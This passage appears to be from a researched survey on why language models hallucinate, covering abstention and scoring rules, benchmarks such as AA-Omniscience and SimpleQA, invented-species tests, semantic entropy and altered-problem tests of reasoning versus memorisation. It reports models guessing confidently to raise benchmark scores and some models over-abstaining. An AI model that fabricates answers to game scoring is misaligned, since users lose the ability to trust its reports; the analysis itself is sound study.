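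In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training data. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 entries about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It rose only half as much as the share because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, also increased.

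Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small neural networks on synthetic biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%. This fits the theory, since the repetition shifted probability towards facts the network had already learned. But in two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. They leave open whether such repetition would make models worse at learning rules, such as the one behind 17 + 38 = 55.

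### Abstention and learnable rules

A model can lower the bound by abstaining. If the model in the birthday example replies "I don't know" instead of guessing about the 200 people, it makes no errors, but it gives 20% of its probability to a sentence that the training source never produced. This raises δ to 20%, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid hallucinating, but a model that lacks many facts cannot do so and also match the distribution of its training text.

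Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to stop a model from guessing. For a given kind of question, a calibrated model abstains as often as the people who wrote its training text did. They abstained when they lacked an answer, which is not the same as when the model lacks one.

"Calibration" can also mean that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model needs something like this second kind of calibration to abstain at the right times, and the theorem does not rule it out. It can even be easier to achieve in a small model. Kalai and colleagues point out in the OpenAI summary that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

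The bound is also weak where a model can learn a rule. A model that has learned to add will give a high probability to true sums it has never seen and a low one to false sums. Its misclassification rate will be close to zero, and so will the minimum that the theorem sets. This doesn't guarantee correct answers, since a model might still give a high probability to one popular falsehood. But Kalai and Vempala saw "no statistical reason" for pretrained models to hallucinate about arithmetic, and suggested that such mistakes might not count as hallucinations.

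Models do make errors on questions with learnable rules, usually because the model is poorly suited to the task. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D" and "EEP", rather than as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word in its chain of thought, checked each letter and correctly answered 1. Checking cannot recover a birthday the model doesn't know, so the bound is not evidence that models cannot reason.

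*Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) makes the assumption about rules easier to see. It defines "innovation" as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In the 2023 framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, because all the training statements are true. Das and Srivastava prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates will also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data cannot prevent this if the model keeps innovating.

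The framework assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, which excludes the cases where reasoning could help. This assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for sums, where knowing the rule is enough to tell true statements from false ones. Without this context, the result seems to support the parrot view, since it suggests that a model goes wrong as soon as it stops repeating its training text.

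### Why guessing survives post-training

The bound does not apply to a model that abstains, so post-training could in principle remove these hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *q* of being right scores *q* points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever *q* is above zero. A model that guessed at 3,650 unknown birthdays would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and it would outscore a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

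"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give a 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, but a 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user solve the problem. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

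The remedy they propose is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. The average score from answering is

*q* − *L*(1 − *q*)

This is greater than zero when *q*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so a model should answer only if its confidence is above

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The table gives this threshold for four penalties, with the average score of a model that answers when it is 80% sure.

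| Penalty *L* | Answer only above | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the question. Making up an expansion for an acronym may do little harm, but overestimating how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest that each test question include its own scoring rule, which they call an "open rubric". A model could then guess when there is no penalty for a wrong answer and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

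The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's smaller models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but with a penalty of one point per error, it would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini would score −5.

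When the prompt told the models that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

### Stating the scoring rule

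The main experiment tested whether the scoring rule would encourage or discourage a developer from adopting a simple method of reducing hallucinations. It used SimpleQA and four models that were at or near the frontier in February 2026. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It submitted the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The method relies on the fact that a model tends to repeat an answer it has learned, while its guesses vary.

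The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty | No rule stated, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
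| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, but it also removed many errors. Judging from the scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still have rejected the check.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. This is partly due to the experiment's design. With no penalty for errors, there was no reason to abstain, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The gains at zero penalty therefore come from a different procedure. Much of the improvement also came from the penalty itself rather than from stating it, since the check already helped all four models when the prompt did not mention the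 penalty.

Stating the rule changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 once the prompt explained the penalty, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt gave the rule, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

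The experiment did not train any models, so it doesn't show that accuracy scores caused today's models to guess, or that new scoring rules would produce models that guess less. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that the incentive is weaker than the argument suggests, because OpenAI released it even though it often declined to answer and was less accurate than its predecessor. Models that follow a stated rule well may not do as well in ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, and the model has to judge that from the question.

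## Tests with obscure and invented subjects

Researchers test how often real models abstain when they lack a fact, because learning theory does not predict this. They can ask a model about something that does not exist, which no training text could have described accurately, or about real facts so obscure that the model has probably not learned them.

### Invented species

For *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026), Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names for bacteria and asked 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 how much they knew about each one.

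The names were of four types, with 50 of each. One type was pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and another was invented Latin, such as *Solispira lumina*. The other two joined a real genus to an invented epithet (*Mycobacterium ferrum*) or an invented genus to a real epithet (*Temporibacter coli*).

In the prompt, Münch and colleagues asked the model to rate the available knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, and gave criteria for each level. "Limited", for example, covered species with fewer than ten scientific articles and no complete genome sequence. They also told the model to reply "NA" if the name did not belong to a recognised species or if it had no information. They counted any of the three ratings as a hallucination.

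The models hallucinated in 33.6% of about 11,400 replies. Their individual rates ranged from 0.5% (one name out of 200) for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 92% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, and xAI's Grok 4 rejected 96%. Larger and newer models generally did better, although gpt-5-nano is small and the much larger GPT-4o did only moderately well.

The wording of the prompt also mattered for a weak model, Llama 3 8B. With the shortest of three prompts, it accepted 98% of the invented names. The second prompt added an instruction to reply "NA" for unrecognised species, which seems to have made little difference by itself, since the model still accepted 97.5%. With the third, which had the detailed criteria, it accepted 74%. Larger models such as GPT-4 accepted at most 1.5% of the names with any of the prompts.

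These rates measure how often models claim knowledge, not how often they invent facts. A model that rates its knowledge of *Mycobacterium ferrum* as "limited" has not yet made a false statement about, for example, the shape of its cells. It may also know enough about the genus *Mycobacterium* to make a reasonable guess about a new member. A model has no such basis for claiming knowledge of "Amber Field".

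The test also cannot detect too much caution, because a program that always printed "NA" would get a perfect score. When Münch and colleagues asked 22 models about 3,884 real species, gpt-5-nano and GPT-4 replied "NA" about twice as often as the others. Some of these two models' success with invented names may therefore come from a general tendency to answer "NA".

Even so, the best results are hard to reconcile with the strong parrot hypothesis. *Solispira lumina* looks like the name of a bacterium, and a model that only followed surface patterns should treat it as one. If a model rejects the name, the cause is something else, perhaps a lack of stored facts about it or a trained tendency to reject unfamiliar names, but the test does not show which.

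### Rare facts in earlier models

Testers who use real facts rarely know whether a model has seen the answer. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose pretraining text was public. For each question, they counted the documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with ten such documents to more than 55% on those with 10,000.

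Kandpal and colleagues tested whether facts that appear in many documents are simply easier. They retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the matching questions fell. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest facts.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each question's subject was. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. For obscure ones, giving the model a relevant passage to read helped more than using a larger model.

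Another possible remedy is to teach a model the missing facts after pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on a mixture of questions, some of which it could already answer. It learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it had previously recalled correctly. This is plausibly because the training rewarded the model for giving answers that its stored knowledge did not support.

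These studies tested models that are now several generations old. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests language models, still finds that among models with published weights, larger ones are generally more accurate on obscure facts. Li's comparison suggests the same. But the largest models can now answer many questions that only a specialist would be expected to know, and developers have found ways to reduce guessing without making a model less accurate.

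### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis measures both kinds of progress with a test called AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was difficult. The results therefore show how models behave near the limits of their knowledge, and the same models would make far fewer mistakes on everyday questions.

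The models have no web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong. Another model then grades the replies. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention.

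Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, and let *n* be their total. Then

accuracy = *c*/*n*

hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which is different from the share of its answers that are wrong.

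In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) had a net score above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39% compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but they guessed more often. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

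Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions and covers as many topics as the old one. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new questions, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

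The leading scores are still far above those of 2025. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It answered 22% of the questions wrongly, which accounts for the difference between the two figures, and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, is therefore 22/32, or about 69%.

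Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest of any model on this version. But its net score is outside the top three, so it is at most 46, which means its accuracy is at most about 48%. Fable 5.1 gives many more correct answers, while Argon is far more likely to abstain when it does not have one.

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly.

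The table compares five models. Figures that Artificial Analysis did not report directly are approximate because they come from applying the formulas to the published results.

| Model | Version of test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
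| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

The Claude Fable scores may partly reflect answers from a different Claude model, because Anthropic's safety system can pass some questions to one. When Artificial Analysis tested the earlier Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of tests, mostly on scientific questions.

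### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

A model can improve its score by knowing more or by guessing less, and a model that does better on one may do worse on the other. Claude 4.5 Haiku knew less than half as much as GPT-5 by this measure, but was much better at declining questions it could not answer. The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists for the first version of the test is 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy figure.

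Successive versions of the same company's models show the difference more clearly, because they answered the same questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose from 65.4% in Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% in Fable 5.1, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 abstained less often, and its correct and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 percentage points as a share of all questions, so the net score did not change.

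OpenAI's models changed in the other direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Astra seems to be better at identifying which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If it had only started declining more questions, it would probably have declined some that it could have answered correctly, and its accuracy would have fallen.

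The hallucination rate can be misleading when models differ greatly in knowledge. Fable 5.1 has a higher rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it fails to find the right answer much less often. Excluding partly correct replies, about 24% of the answers Fable 5.1 gave were wrong, compared with 46% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The two models took different versions of the test, but the gap is large. The share of given answers that are wrong is more useful than the hallucination rate for deciding whether to trust an answer.

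The questions that count towards the rate also differ between models. The questions Fable 5.1 misses are probably harder, on average, than those Claude 4.1 Opus misses, and they may more often involve subjects that the model has only partly learned. Calderon and colleagues also found that models sometimes give wrong answers about facts they have stored.

The leading model also varies by subject, which a single score does not show. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

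### Finding a model's boundary from outside

A user cannot tell from a model's overall score whether it knows the answer to a particular question. Researchers can look for signs of that knowledge inside the network, but other methods need only the model's output.

The simplest test is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, as Kalai and colleagues did in the SimpleQA experiment. Comparing the exact words works poorly, though, because "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" mean the same thing.

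Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers and uses a language model to put those with the same meaning into one group. In its simplest form, if *p*ₖ is the share of the answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

If ten answers are all Paris in different words, they form one group and *H* is zero. If they split into groups of five, three and two, *H* is about 1.03. If all ten differ in meaning, *H* is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is making up an answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

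Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual procedure for grouping answers can give different results depending on the order in which it compares them, and that one mistaken judgement can merge or split groups. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups, and report more stable uncertainty estimates when there are few samples.

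Better grouping cannot detect an error the model makes every time. If a false belief is common in the training text, all ten answers may repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of zero. A model can also be consistently wrong because it applies a sensible generalisation to an exception. Münch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned *Brucella cytisi* and *Brucella grignonensis* to biosafety level 3, although both belong to level 1, the least restrictive. Other species of *Brucella* are dangerous, and taxonomists had only recently moved *B. cytisi* into the genus. Repeated sampling would probably not reveal this kind of error.

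Variation can be misleading too. A model asked several times to name a river in France might answer the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône. The entropy would be high, even though every answer was right.

Another method is to ask the model how confident it is. Münch and colleagues compared the models' ratings of their own knowledge of real species with their accuracy. They used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to each possible answer so that a model cannot score well just by choosing the most common one. It averaged 72.6% for species where the models rated their knowledge "limited", 76.2% for "moderate" and 79.7% for "extensive".

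The ratings were therefore informative, but the difference between the lowest and highest was only about seven percentage points. They were much more useful for some traits than for others. When Münch and colleagues kept only the species rated "extensive", balanced accuracy rose from 69.5% to 98.1% on Gram staining, a standard way to classify bacteria, but fell by seven points on tolerance of extreme environments.

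Confident answers were not always correct either. Münch and colleagues searched the scientific literature to check a sample of new claims about traits missing from their database. Of the 26 claims about "extensive" species for which the search gave a clear result, the literature supported 21.

Models also use the same scale differently. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as "extensive" for 1,391 of the 3,884 real species, while GPT-4 did so for 111. GPT-4's ratings were more closely related to the number of web pages that mentioned each species. A user would need to test a model on questions with known answers before relying on its stated confidence.

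In Wang and Lu's tests, a method labelled "Verb", which appears to use the model's own statement of confidence, identified only 16–30% of the unanswerable questions, far fewer than their entropy method. But the entropy method handled only 61–80% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with at least 95% for "Verb". Its better detection therefore came partly from flagging more answers overall, including good ones. All three models in the study were small and are now old, so newer ones may behave differently.

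Wang and Lu also automated the search for the boundary. A large model writes a question on a chosen topic, and the smaller model under test answers it. A program then calculates the entropy of the answer from the probabilities that the smaller model gave to possible words. The search earns a reward equal to the change in entropy from the previous answer:

reward = |*E*(previous) − *E*(current)|

A sharp change suggests that one question fell inside the boundary and the other outside it. The search is trained by trial and error to generate questions that produce such changes, and a threshold separates the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones. This could find gaps that a fixed list of questions would miss, and the search can add to its own list as the model changes.

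Like repeated sampling, the search counts a confidently repeated falsehood as knowledge. It may also classify a known answer as unknown if the model could phrase it in many ways, because it measures uncertainty about words instead of meanings. The search needs access to word probabilities, which many commercial products do not provide. Checking the answers against a reliable source would catch the confident errors, but only on topics where such a source exists.

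## Tests that alter familiar problems

Researchers usually test whether a model reasons by changing a problem that models already solve, because questions about missing facts cannot show this. Some changes make the remembered answer wrong. Others keep the method, and sometimes the answer, but alter the names or wording so that the question no longer matches a stored copy. Researchers then compare scores on the original and altered versions.

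The sum 27 + 58 is 85 in base ten but 86 in base nine. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. Seven plus eight is fifteen, or one nine with six left over, so the last digit is 6 and 1 carries. Two plus five plus the carried 1 is 8. A model that answers 85 to the base-nine question has probably relied on what it learned about base ten.

That doesn't necessarily mean the model looked up a stored sum. It could have added the columns with the ordinary carrying rule, which doesn't work in other bases, or it could have misunderstood "base nine".

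### Changed rules and unusual answers

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 pairs of tasks on this principle and gave them to four models, including GPT-4. The models had to add in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and work with "ThonPy", a made-up programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They also had to judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places, and find chords on a guitar with retuned strings.

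The models generally did much worse on the changed tasks. In arithmetic, some fell from near-perfect scores to almost zero. On most tasks they still did better than chance, so part of what they had learned carried over.

To check that a model had understood a changed rule, Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question that depended on it. For base nine, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20, because base nine has no digit 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still lost accuracy on the main tasks, so misunderstanding the instructions does not explain most of its failures.

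All four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rarer. This suggests that practice with particular bases matters, and that some of the "altered" problems were already familiar. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base ten but left it substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16. When the numbers grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases.

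Models that did well on the ordinary version of a task usually did well on the changed one too, and problems that were harder in one version were harder in the other. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can do some reasoning and some reciting.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, kept the rule the same and varied how common the answer was. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely English sentence, and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. Shifting letters is equally easy in both cases, so GPT-4 was probably relying partly on how likely the words were. McCoy and colleagues still found it remarkable that a system trained to predict the next word could decode such ciphers at all, and they did not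 treat the results as proof of parroting.

### School mathematics with new numbers

Many tests of mathematical reasoning used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The best models soon answered nearly all of its test questions, but by then copies of the questions had spread across the web. So in 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems, called GSM1k. They matched the two sets on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were.

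Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. The gap tended to be larger for models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, which suggests that leaked questions had raised their scores. Even those models kept most of their score on the new problems, so memorised questions accounted for only part of their success.

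For GSM-Symbolic, published later that year, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and automatically filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. Most models did worse than on the original problems, and some models' scores varied by more than ten percentage points from one set to another. The scores of a model that followed the same steps each time should have varied less, although new numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

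In another version, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and by 17.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

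These errors fit the idea that models fill in templates, because almost every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. They are weaker evidence that models memorise answers, since 185 was not the answer to any earlier version. A person might also take the remark about small kiwis as a hint that they should not be counted. Researchers would need to give people the same problems to tell how much of the drop is peculiar to models.

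### A score for memorisation

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) turned the comparison into a single score. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights." If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement would be false, which is impossible. Bob is therefore a knave and Ann a knight. If Bob instead says "We are of different kinds", Ann is the knave and Bob the knight.

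A program can make such changes automatically and calculate the new solution. Xie and colleagues define the memorisation score as

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

Accuracy is the share of the original puzzles the model solves, and consistency is the share of those it still solves after a small change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 60/90) = 0.3.

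A low score is a sign of reasoning only if accuracy is high, because a model that solves almost nothing also gets a low score. Random errors can also raise the score. If a model has memorised nothing but solves any given puzzle with probability *q*, its average score will be *q*(1 − *q*). This average is 0.16 for a model that is right 80% of the time, and it never exceeds 0.25.

Xie and colleagues found memorisation scores well above that limit after training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. Scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles used in training. They were generally lower on puzzles the models had not seen, as one would expect if training had caused the memorisation. Changing a puzzle's logic lowered accuracy more than changing its wording, except that accuracy fell almost to zero when the wording was changed to say that knights lie and knaves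 tell the truth.

As training continued, the models memorised more of the training puzzles but also became more accurate on unseen ones, including puzzles with a different number of people. Among the training puzzles that Llama 3 8B solved, it could still solve a growing share after small changes.

A model's memorisation score and its consistency can rise together if its accuracy also rises. Suppose that early in training a model solves 40% of the puzzles and fails 60% of those after a change. Its score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it later solves all of the puzzles and fails 45% of them after a change, its score rises to 0.45, even though it has become more consistent.

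The clearest evidence of learning came from GPT-4o-mini after training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles. The training data gave answers but no reasoning steps, yet the model went from solving almost no new eight-person puzzles to solving 52% of them. Guessing would have solved about one in 256, because each of the eight people can be either a knight or a knave. Evidence that a model has memorised its training problems therefore doesn't rule out that it has also learned a method for solving them.

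Without special training, these puzzles were hard for the 17 models in the study. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 solved 86% of the eight-person puzzles, but no other model solved more than 11%.

### Missing options, new names and rewritten code

More recent tests extend the approach beyond logic and mathematics. The table shows the accuracy of selected models on five of them. The tests alter their problems in such different ways that the sizes of the drops in accuracy are not comparable between tests.

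| Test | What changes | Model | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (Sánchez Salido and colleagues) | "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| | | o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Naming speakers in television scripts (Jiang and Ferraro) | Characters' names | GPT-4o | 78% | 32% |
| Answering questions about *Friends* (Jiang and Ferraro) | Characters' names | GPT-4o | 44% | 39% |
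| Predicting a program's output (Wang and colleagues) | Inputs and expected outputs | DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 65% |
| Questions about a document (Tighidet and colleagues) | Names, numbers and dates | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 92% |

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) altered exam questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice set covering 57 subjects, and from a private set of Spanish university entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", so the model could no longer succeed by recognising a familiar answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private questions.

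Part of the drop may come from a learned bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions, far below the 25% that random guessing would give. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned that "none of the others" is rarely the right choice. A model with that bias could reject the option even if it had correctly ruled out the rest.

The test doesn't stop a model from answering correctly by recalling facts either. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers", a model that recalls Canberra can choose the last option.

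Sánchez Salido and colleagues also expected larger drops in a question's original language, because models were more likely to have seen that version, but on average the drops were slightly larger in the translations. *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), a summary of their follow-up, describes the differences between languages as minimal. It still finds that altering the public questions lowers scores more, and that recent models trained for reasoning lose much less than others.

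Memory plays a different part in stories, where readers are supposed to use what they know about the characters. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) tested three models on six tasks based on novels, films and television. The largest drop in accuracy was in identifying which character spoke each line of a script, where replacing the characters' names with Chinese ones cut GPT-4o's accuracy by 46 percentage points.

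Recognising Sheldon from *The Big Bang Theory* by the way he talks also relies on memory, and the new names make that knowledge harder to apply. Jiang and Ferraro added character descriptions to make up for this, but they had little effect. The new names may also have caused confusion. *Beyond Math* describes them as keeping each character's gender, yet the names it lists for *Friends* match a set that its appendix labels as gender-swapped. GPT-4o lost only about 6 points on questions about *Friends* when the passage it was given contained the answer. The larger drop therefore shows mainly that GPT-4o knew the programmes.

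In *RepoReasoner*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used tests from public software projects, each of which checks that a piece of code returns a particular value. They hid the value and asked seven models to predict it by tracing the program through several files. They then had an AI tool write new versions of the tests with different inputs. All seven models did worse on the new versions, by between 3 and 9 percentage points.

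Wang and colleagues describe the two versions as logically identical and attribute the drop partly to memorisation. But they had told the tool to design "a more complex test case" and to consider unusual inputs, so the rewritten problems may be harder. Another of their results supports this explanation. DeepSeek-R1's drop was 4.1 points when it received exactly the files it needed, but 1.3 points when a search program chose the files. GPT-4.1 Mini's drop shrank from 7.8 points to 2.5. A model that remembered the original values should have kept its advantage on the original tests even with less useful files.

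### Remembered facts against a supplied document

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep the two versions equally difficult. They chose the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and prepared 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article reported fourteen casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new numbers also had to add up. An AI agent drafted the material and 15 people checked it, correcting almost half of the questions and answers.

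All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles when the correct answer changed along with the details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, was the most accurate model on both versions. Its accuracy across all questions fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, a small drop that made its error rate nearly 1.8 times as high.

Tighidet and colleagues also compared the models' wrong answers about fictitious articles with the real articles. The two should often match if a model skips the document and recalls the real fact. On questions that required reasoning, only 1.0–3.2% of errors matched. The rate stayed low in four models even when the researchers kept the familiar names and changed only the numbers and dates. This is evidence against simple recall as the main cause of the errors.

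Familiar material still helped in some way. Most of the models also did significantly worse at finding answers that the document stated outright, which requires little reasoning. Invented names might be harder to track because they tend to break into more tokens. But for one model whose training text is public, Tighidet and colleagues found no clear link between how often an article's original names appeared in that text and how much accuracy fell when they were replaced.

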